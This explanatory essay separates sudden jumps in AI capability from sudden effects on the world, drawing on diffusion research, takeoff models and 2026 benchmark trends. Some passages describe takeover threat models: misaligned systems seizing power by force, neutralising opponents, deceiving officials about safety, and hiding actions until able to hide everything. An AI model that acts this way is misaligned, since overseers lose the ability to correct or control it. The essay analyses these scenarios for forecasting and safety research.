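# Sudden AI capabilities and sudden effects on the world: how the two differ and what separates them

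## From a new capability to a changed world

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause two kinds of abrupt change. AI systems could suddenly gain abilities, so that a task no system can do one year is routine the next. AI could also suddenly affect economic output, jobs, security or who holds power. These two changes can come years apart, and either can happen without the other, though people often treat them as a single event.

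Steam power took decades to change the British economy after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) found that steam drew level with water as a source of power in Britain only in 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles accounted for almost half of all steam power. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main boost to British productivity at about 80 years. The journal version (Crafts 2004) dates the peak to about a hundred years after the invention. Much of the delay came from how much coal the engines burned. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in the older Newcomen engine took 12.5 in Watt's, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in those of the early twentieth.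 Until high-pressure engines arrived, a mill owner with a good stream often had little reason to switch to steam.

The atomic bomb had large effects within weeks of its first test. American scientists set off the test device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 14 August, according to a timeline by the US National Park Service. The Department of Energy's *Dawn of the Atomic Era, 1945* credits the bombs only with helping to bring about the surrender. But the Hiroshima bomb alone killed and wounded tens of thousands of people, three weeks after the test showed that such a device would work.

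The slow part of the atomic bomb's development came before the test. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the project to build a weapon employed about 130,000 people at its peak. After the test, one government had to decide whether to use the bomb. The steam engine spread slowly after its invention, while the engine improved and thousands of mine and mill owners each decided whether it was worth buying.

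### The stages in between

The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when it has widespread effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), divides this path into four stages for AI. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text to produce and analyse language. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. For a disruptive technology, diffusion can require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms and laws.

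Legal work gives an example of each stage. The invention was a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this score is little evidence of how well a model can practise law, because the exam emphasises memorised subject matter, at which language models excel, and gives less weight to skills that are hard to test. Innovation comes when a company builds a legal research tool on the model, an example from the law journal Jotwell's review of their work. The company then has to keep the model from inventing cases. Adoption happens when a lawyer decides to run searches through the tool. Diffusion would mean that law firms use it routinely, and have changed how they train juniors, check drafts and charge clients in order to do so.

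Each stage has its own evidence and its own obstacles. The table follows Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | How researchers measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | Herding of researchers around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
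| Adoption | Surveys of users | Learning curves and safety |
| Diffusion | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Much confusion about AI comes from treating evidence about one stage as evidence about another. A benchmark score measures what a model can do under test conditions, not whether anyone uses it. Surveys of users can also mislead about how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

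An AI product may go unused even when it is widely available. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means making a capability available to users. Their example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on any given day. Developers have noticed the problem, and OpenAI has engineers who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit its models into their work.

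The stages also feed back into one another. When a product has to learn from use, slow adoption delays improvements to the product as well as its effects. Better self-driving cars allowed more realistic tests, which produced better data for improving the cars, but this loop took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough to run on real roads. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess through a similar loop of playing against itself, needed only a few hours to outplay any human.

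Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large economic effects will take decades even if methods improve very quickly. Their scheme suits products that many people must choose to use. It applies much less to something like the atomic bomb, which needed only one user, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

### General-purpose technologies and how economists measure them

Economists expect long delays mainly from general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions. The definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who suggest the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer as examples. They call the last feature "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the general technology makes research more productive in the industries that use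 it.

Such a technology tends to bring its benefits slowly. Early versions are poor, as Watt's low-pressure engine was, and much of the benefit depends on inventions that other people have yet to make. Britain's first major steam railway opened in 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, and the main routes were in place only by the early 1850s. American factory owners waited about 40 years for the main benefit of electricity, partly because they had to redesign their factories. Whether AI belongs in this class is still debatable, but most of the writers cited here assume that it does.

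The usual picture of how a technology spreads is an S-shaped curve. Plot the share of potential users who have taken it up against time, and the line tends to rise slowly, then steeply, then level off as few people remain to convert. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where p is the share of users at time t, m is the date at which half have adopted, and r sets the pace. Suppose r is 0.5 per year. The technology then takes nearly five years to go from 1 to 10 per cent of users and a little under nine more to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Around the midpoint it gains about 12 percentage points a year. Someone who ignored it at 1 per cent and looked again at 50 per cent would report an explosion, although r never changed. Real curves are less regular than this, and a curve of users leaves out how much each of them uses the thing, which for AI in 2024 made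 a large difference.

To find out whether a technology has changed the economy, economists often look at total factor productivity. This is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. If Y is output, K capital, L labour, and s_K and s_L the shares of national income that go to capital and labour, then

growth of total factor productivity = growth of Y − (s_K × growth of K) − (s_L × growth of L).

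Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 4 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and that capital receives 0.3 of income and labour 0.7. Capital then explains 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour 0.7. The remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity. In Britain between 1780 and 1830, at the height of the industrial revolution, total factor productivity grew by only about 0.3 per cent a year according to the estimates Crafts uses, and steam contributed little even to that.

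The measure has limits that matter for AI. It is a remainder, so it includes anything the statistics miss. It also captures only part of what a technology contributes, because new machines are counted as capital, so Crafts adds the contribution from capital to it. Even that sum doesn't show how fast the economy would have grown without steam, which depends on what investors would have built instead.

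### Takeoff, by capability and by impact

In writing about AI, takeoff means the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it. Some authors, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, start later and measure from human-level AI to systems far beyond it. The most relevant definition here is from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The report measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Davidson admits that the starting point is somewhat arbitrary. AI might reach 5 per cent through a single success such as automated driving, while at 50 per cent it might already have transformed the economy.

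Under this definition, an AI system can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. World output was about 100 trillion dollars a year when Davidson wrote, and roughly half of it went to pay for human labour, so AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the work could add something like 10 trillion dollars a year. The AI would still have passed the 20 per cent mark if nobody deployed it, even though it would then add nothing to output.

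The *Takeoff speeds report*, the longer text behind the summary, therefore names the two separately. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one, comparable to the industrial revolution. Davidson thought impact takeoff speed was probably more important and harder to forecast, because more factors influence it.

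A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but in Davidson's account impact can also be slower or more sudden than progress in capabilities. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of the economy and ease only over decades, which would make impact slow. Regulation might instead hold AI's economic effect near zero until a system that nobody controls suddenly takes power by force, and impact would then be far more abrupt than the progress that led up to it.

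The distinction between new capabilities and their effects on the world explains some disagreements between experts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only in 2116. Part of that 69-year gap probably comes from wording, since changes in phrasing alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. But people who share definitions and data still differ about timelines, and Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of capability gains and the speed of social transformation as separate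 disagreements.

Davidson's scenario of a forcible takeover depends on AI systems being both autonomous and misaligned, two properties that are easy to confuse. An autonomous system carries out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, and a misaligned one pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A coding agent that works alone for a day and delivers what its user asked for is autonomous but not misaligned. A chatbot that flatters people against its developer's wishes is slightly misaligned, even if all it does is reply. Autonomy could shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled staff, but a firm must still choose to adopt the system. A system that was autonomous, misaligned and capable enough might act without anyone's approval.

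The gap between what AI can do and what it has changed depends on which obstacles slow its impact and whom they slow. Some obstacles are decisions that people must make, such as a regulator licensing a product or a manager buying it. Others are physical. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stay as they are. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, while an AI company that uses a new model for its own research needs far fewer people to agree. A misaligned system that could act without permission might not need anyone's consent, though it would still need computers and electricity.

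## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

An improvement is sudden only by comparison with what the earlier trend led people to expect. The research group AI Impacts turned this idea into a measure for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies meant to inform forecasts about AI. The size of a jump is the number of extra years the earlier trend would have needed to bring the same improvement:

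size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly progress − years since the last value.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new device then reaches 800 units. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

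A capability discontinuity is a jump of this kind in what AI systems can do. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. The trend must be well established because a surprising data point means little when the earlier data were sparse or noisy.

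People applying the formula have to judge whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, and when faster progress counts as a new trend. AI Impacts usually started a new trend at the third point, so its expectations changed only after two jumps in a row. It also did not assess any point with fewer than two earlier ones. Many tests of AI are so new that this rule excludes most of their history.

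### Ten jumps larger than a century

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from social media, personal contacts and a public bounty, then pursued those it could find data for. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends, or 38 according to its summary. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
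|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
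| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. That is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped. In any given year, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump. When these jumps occurred, they accounted for an average of 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend.

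The data are unreliable in places. Nobody had a full record of ship sizes, so AI Impacts compared the *Great Eastern* with Royal Navy warships. The size of those warships roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, rather than about 400. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each count as a jump of over a thousand years, perhaps only because records of earlier machines are missing. Grace expects many small errors but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

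Some of the jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft grew steadily faster after 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it, roughly 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed showed up in the record all at once. Grace thinks anyone watching rockets improve could likewise have forecast the missile jump of 1957.

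AI might produce a similar effect, because a system that replaces a worker outright needs every skill the job requires, and by the time it has the last one it may be far better than people at the others. AI Impacts considers this argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board). It answers that people can usually use a machine's strengths before the machine can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, since a driver can't use a computer's reaction time while still doing the steering.

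AI Impacts was also unconvinced by the other arguments for a jump near AGI. One is that human brains differ little from those of other apes, but human achievements differ enormously, so a small improvement in AI might also have huge results. But evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and much of the human advantage may come from language and shared knowledge rather than individual intelligence. Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that somebody will suddenly find. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It also doubts that AI that improves AI will produce explosive progress, because most feedback loops never come to dominate. This reply is weaker than the others because it gives no reason to think this loop is typical.

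AI Impacts treats the matter as open, and it had confirmed only about five jumps when it reached its view. Grace later found them more common than she had expected, "though still not that common". AI Impacts also had little direct evidence about AI. Chess programs showed no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard approach to image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Both cases predate today's language models.

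### The choice of metric

The largest jump in the table, in explosive power per kilogram, disappears if one measures cost instead of weight. Engineers rate explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the material. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from 0.5 to 2, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken some 5,600 years, based on these rounded numbers. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years.

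The same page estimates the cost, in 2014 dollars, of explosive power equal to a ton of TNT. TNT cost about 10,500 dollars in 1920. In 1946, an additional atomic bomb cost about 16,800 dollars per ton, or about 111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the bombs made by then. By these figures, nuclear weapons did not make explosive power cheaper. The evidence is weak, because the TNT price covers only the material while the bomb price covers a finished weapon, and AI Impacts found no long series of prices from which to draw a trend.

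A third metric, cost per person killed, gives a different result from the first two. Paul Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* uses it to compare atomic bombs with firebombing. It roughly estimates that the two were about level during the war, even counting the cost of developing the bomb, and that by 1950 the bomb was about ten times cheaper. That is very fast progress, but it took several years. Christiano also thinks the case is unusual because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. None of these metrics measures how the bomb changed war and politics.

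Value for money may change more smoothly than technical performance. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and so find many small ones. AI Impacts also gives the hypothetical example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more valuable once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to build one. Bullet speed would leap, but the price would rise too, so value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as theory and doesn't know how well history supports it. If it holds for AI, a new model's test score could jump because its developer spent far more on it, with little change in what each dollar buys.

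### Fast progress without a break

Progress can also be extremely fast without any jump. Davidson argued in 2023 that takeoff, from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all, might take less than a year even if AI improved continuously. The argument depends on a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" the second system needs, meaning the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. The speed is how quickly developers increase that quantity. If the second system needs G times as much, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

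length of takeoff in years = log G / log g.

Davidson's best guess for G was 10,000, and he thought g would probably exceed 5 and could reach 100. With G at 10,000, takeoff lasts 5.7 years if g is 5 and two years if g is 100. With G at only 10, it lasts about 17 months if g is 5 and six months if g is 100. Within each example, the monthly percentage growth stays the same, so none of them involves a break in the trend.

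One argument for a small G comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have roughly three times as many synapses, and training a model three times larger on correspondingly more data takes about ten times the computing power. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20 per cent of human cognitive work even if their brains were adapted to it, and humans can do all of it, so the gap between 20 per cent and all of it might be only about a tenfold increase in computing power. Partial automation is also hard to use, because the tasks in a job depend on one another and firms usually take decades to reorganise work around a machine that does only some of them. AI that is useful for a fifth of the work might therefore arrive only shortly before AI that can do everything.

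To support a high g, Davidson pointed to trends that were already steep. By some estimates, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms was doubling every 10 to 16 months, and the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every two and a half years. Spending also had room to grow. The world then spent about $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research, while AI at the 20 per cent mark could add roughly $10 trillion to output. AI would also do part of the research. Davidson guessed that progress would be 1.3 times as fast with a fifth of AI research tasks automated, and 1.8 times as fast with two-fifths automated.

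The main weakness of the chimpanzee comparison is its assumption that ability lies on a single scale. AI might be able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks because of particular strengths, such as memory, tireless attention or skill at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and still be far from automating the rest. Similarly, Davidson thinks people may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. Growth in effective compute might also slow, because developers can raise the share of the world's chips they use for training only so far, chip production is hard to expand, and new researchers take years to train. Governments or companies might deliberately slow development too.

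Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25 per cent chance to a takeoff shorter than one year, 50 per cent to one shorter than three years and 80 per cent to one shorter than ten. The chance of a takeoff shorter than one year was about 15 per cent if only continuous progress was counted. If AGI needed a hundred-thousandth of the training computation that Davidson expected, the overall chance of a takeoff within a year rose to 40 per cent. Davidson called the probabilities "very much in flux", and they are mainly useful for showing how much takeoff speed depends on the size of the gap.

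### Testing the definition on recent AI

Two test results from 2026 look like obvious jumps. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment in it and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its top level, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

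Scores like these cannot settle whether AI jumped. A percentage has a floor and a ceiling, so even steady improvement traces an S-curve, much like the spread of a technology. A standard statistical model makes the chance of a correct answer

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the AI model, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a test whose questions are all equally hard, with a = 1, and a series of models whose ability rises by half a unit every month from five units below the difficulty. The score starts at 0.7 per cent and is still under 5 per cent after four months. It reaches 50 per cent after ten months and 95 per cent after sixteen. Ability never sped up.

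A test can miss progress while scores are still near the minimum, and it can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the level needed to score 100 per cent. The two pairs of scores also include no earlier trend, so AI Impacts' rule would exclude them. They show that AI improved very fast on these tasks, but not whether it improved in a jump or rapidly and continuously.

Broader indices avoid part of this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of statistical model to place results from dozens of benchmarks on one scale, with easier tests separating the weaker models and harder tests the stronger ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this index and three other measures for a change in trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well each curve predicted the later part. Three of the four measures had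 sped up. A separate straight line for reasoning models described these best, showing a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built on unusual programming puzzles, had not sped up, though it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The old trend in Epoch AI's index rose by a little over 6 points a year and would have reached 134.3 by December 2024. OpenAI's o1, the first full reasoning model, scored 142.7 that month, which put it 8.4 points above the trend, or about 1.3 years of earlier progress. This was a clear departure, since Epoch AI puts the top of the 90 per cent range for the next model on the old trend at about 139, but it was far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

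That threshold suits slow technologies better than AI. Ten years of progress on the old trend would be about 64 points, almost the whole gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model Meta released in early 2023, and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model of June 2026. Because AI moves this fast, a jump equal to one year of progress could matter more than a jump equal to centuries of progress in the height of pyramids.

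The steeper slope has since mattered more than the jump. Claude Fable 5 scored almost exactly on the new line, which climbs 14 points a year. The old line would have reached that score nearly three years later. Epoch AI took these data on 1 September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its successors entered the index, so the data can't show whether the models behind the latest test results broke the trend again.

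Other tests for a break broadly agree that AI sped up, but they disagree about when.

| Measure | Date of break | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, from 2023 | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to 2021 | April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | – | 40 per cent faster |
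| Efficiency in choosing AI experiments | December 2025 | Doubles every 14 months | Doubles every 3 months |

The second and third rows come from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which warned that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also dated a break to April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the factor of two that its researchers had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

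With so few models, curves that imply very different futures can fit the same data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data, one for basic language models and another for reasoning, and forecast that progress would soon level off unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Epoch AI's index, which is a different measure, rose from 156 in February to 162 in June 2026.

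A single model can also look like a jump on one index and ordinary on another. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after its previous leading model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's own version, which probably contains more programming and long tasks, Mythos made about six months of progress in two, a jump of four months by AI Impacts' formula. METR's tests could not easily resolve the difference, because their longest task took 30 hours and Todd expected Mythos to have a time horizon of around 40. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Todd thought the most likely explanation was chance or an unusually big training run.

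The sharpest break so far is in AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models use computing power when they choose experiments, compared with human experts. To test for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn compared a single straight trend with two separate trends split at each possible date, then checked the result against 3,000 simulated series that had no break. The best-fitting break was on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Efficiency had been doubling about every 14 months, and since then it has doubled about every three, though the new figure is considerably uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 1.7 to 5 months. The trend became steeper, so this is fast continuous progress rather than a discontinuity. It bears directly on Davidson's premise that AI would speed up its own development.

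METR assessed that premise at Anthropic in October 2026. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgment.

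## What counts as a sudden change in the world

An impact discontinuity is a jump in AI's effect on some part of the world to far above the earlier trend. Anyone predicting one needs to specify which part. If AI put 300,000 translators out of work in a year, the effect on translation would be drastic, but fewer than one in ten thousand of the world's workers would have lost their jobs.

Arguments about AI mostly concern output, employment, security, science and control over the future, and each needs its own measure. A reader commenting on *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, asked which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists, since economic output did not. The number of working typists would have shown it. For security, one could measure how many people an attacker needs to do a given amount of damage, and for science,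 how many open problems researchers solve in a year. Control over the future has no obvious unit and no yearly trend, so AI Impacts' formula for the size of a jump does not work for it.

### World output

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known definition based on output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

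A slow takeoff in this sense would still be far faster than anything in economic history. Output doubles in four years if it grows by 19 per cent a year, but in 23 years at 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate. Suppose growth is 3 per cent in year one and the rate doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 96 per cent. Output more than doubles over years two to five, before any one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow. If the growth rate triples every year instead, to 9, 27, 81 and 243 per cent, the first one-year doubling begins early in year four. By then, output has grown by only about 60 per cent over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast.

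AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. Only two periods looked like fast takeoffs, both before 3000 BC, so by this test the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, though it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, though the records are sparse.

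Christiano chose output because he thought it a good barometer of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. Three years later, he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the essay in detail (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). The essay mainly argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both claims are right, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already upended, and people will probably be alarmed by then.

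Output is a poor gauge of technical progress, however, because it depends heavily on whatever AI has not made cheaper. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can help produce and half on goods that it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same income buys 1.8 times as much of the original mix. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, a thousandfold larger reduction, the same income still buys only almost twice as much.

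### Growth and the point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, is the wrong metric for anyone worried about catastrophe. What matters is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to avert a catastrophe from AI. It might come when a misaligned system finishes training or goes into use, or years earlier. Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

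Faster growth would be an effect of better AI, so Kokotajlo compares using growth to forecast AI with using temperature records to forecast how much fossil fuel people will burn. The point of no return would also be an effect of better AI, but perhaps of different abilities. Each effect would follow after a lag of its own:

date of faster growth = C_g + L_g

date of the point of no return = C_p + L_p

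When AI affects the world depends on when it gains the necessary abilities and how long they take to have their effect. Suppose AI that could speed up growth arrives in 2030 and takes six years to spread through the economy, while AI that could take control arrives in 2033 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return comes in 2034, two years before growth accelerates, even though the abilities behind growth came first. If AI took only two years to spread, growth would accelerate in 2032 and give some warning.

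Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the lag for growth might be longer. To speed up the whole economy, AI may have to replace many workers, which would require it to cost less than they do. But a political faction might need only one very capable AI adviser, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Faster growth may also require companies to design products, test them and build factories, while a misaligned system might only have to persuade officials that its developers' safety methods had worked. As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European empires conquered much of the world before world output accelerated.

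Kokotajlo says the argument isn't conclusive, and that growth could accelerate first. The argument does show that nobody can assume the two dates will coincide. But Kokotajlo also puts the burden of proof on people who think they probably will. That seems too strong, because both effects depend on AI becoming more capable in general, which would tend to bring the dates together.

Kokotajlo also replaces Christiano's definition with one that doesn't mention growth. Under his definition, takeoff is slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, smaller AI failures give people warning, AI systems differ from one another, many projects share the lead, people are worried, and the world is visibly changing fast. He describes two scenarios in which takeoff is slow by one definition and fast by the other.

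In one scenario, AI products are highly profitable and everybody is alarmed, but new technology takes years to spread widely enough to raise world output. A misaligned AGI then appears and needs much less time than that to neutralise its opponents, so people lose control while economic growth is still ordinary. By the time robots and self-driving cars invented years earlier have spread, far better AI exists, and growth rises from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period at around 30 per cent. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition but fast by Christiano's.

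In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres, partners with a leading company and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 to run per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, but too expensive to do much of the world's work. It also has to obtain more computing power and overcome restrictions on what it may do. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles within a single year, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though people lose control early and with little warning.

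One objection is that output is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would still prefer a vague definition of the right thing, though people could then argue indefinitely about whether a takeoff had been slow. Critics might also say AI will surely become a big business before it becomes dangerous, so forecasters could watch the market value of AI companies. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be a much better measure than output.

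The hardest objection for Kokotajlo is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take control, so some extra economic growth should come first. He replies that growth might not speed up until AI had automated perhaps 30 per cent of human tasks, and that those tasks might well include enough to cause a point of no return. The 30 per cent is a guess, and the reply also fails if taking control requires some rare skill that AI gains late.

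### Christiano's case for a warning

In their debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that AI could eventually transform the world very quickly, but disagreed about the years before that. Christiano still expected economic growth to speed up first, which would serve as a warning. Yudkowsky thought world output would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

Christiano expected AI to become more useful by small steps in every field, until its contribution matched that of people. The speed of takeoff from there would depend on how long AI took to double its impact, which he put at about a year rather than weeks. In AI research, once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the six-month doubling and all those after it would fit into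 one year. People would have had years of increasingly useful AI before that year began.

Christiano also thought competition would prevent any project from leaping far ahead. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, improved so sharply partly because a large laboratory had entered a field of small teams. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it became dangerous, leaving few easy gains to find. If a system could improve itself to world-ending power in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month.

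Yudkowsky denied that a nearly complete technology has nearly the same effect as a complete one, citing the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Effects can also depend on a threshold. For example, an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

Much of Yudkowsky's case depended on regulation delaying new technology. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so faster design hardly helps. He added that a company about to end the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved it until a few years later. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that it was unlikely that every government would block these improvements.

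Their disagreement was therefore partly about how willing societies are to use AI. Christiano conceded that an abrupt takeoff was very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people would not or could not use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. His forecast of gradual change depends on people using AI as it improves.

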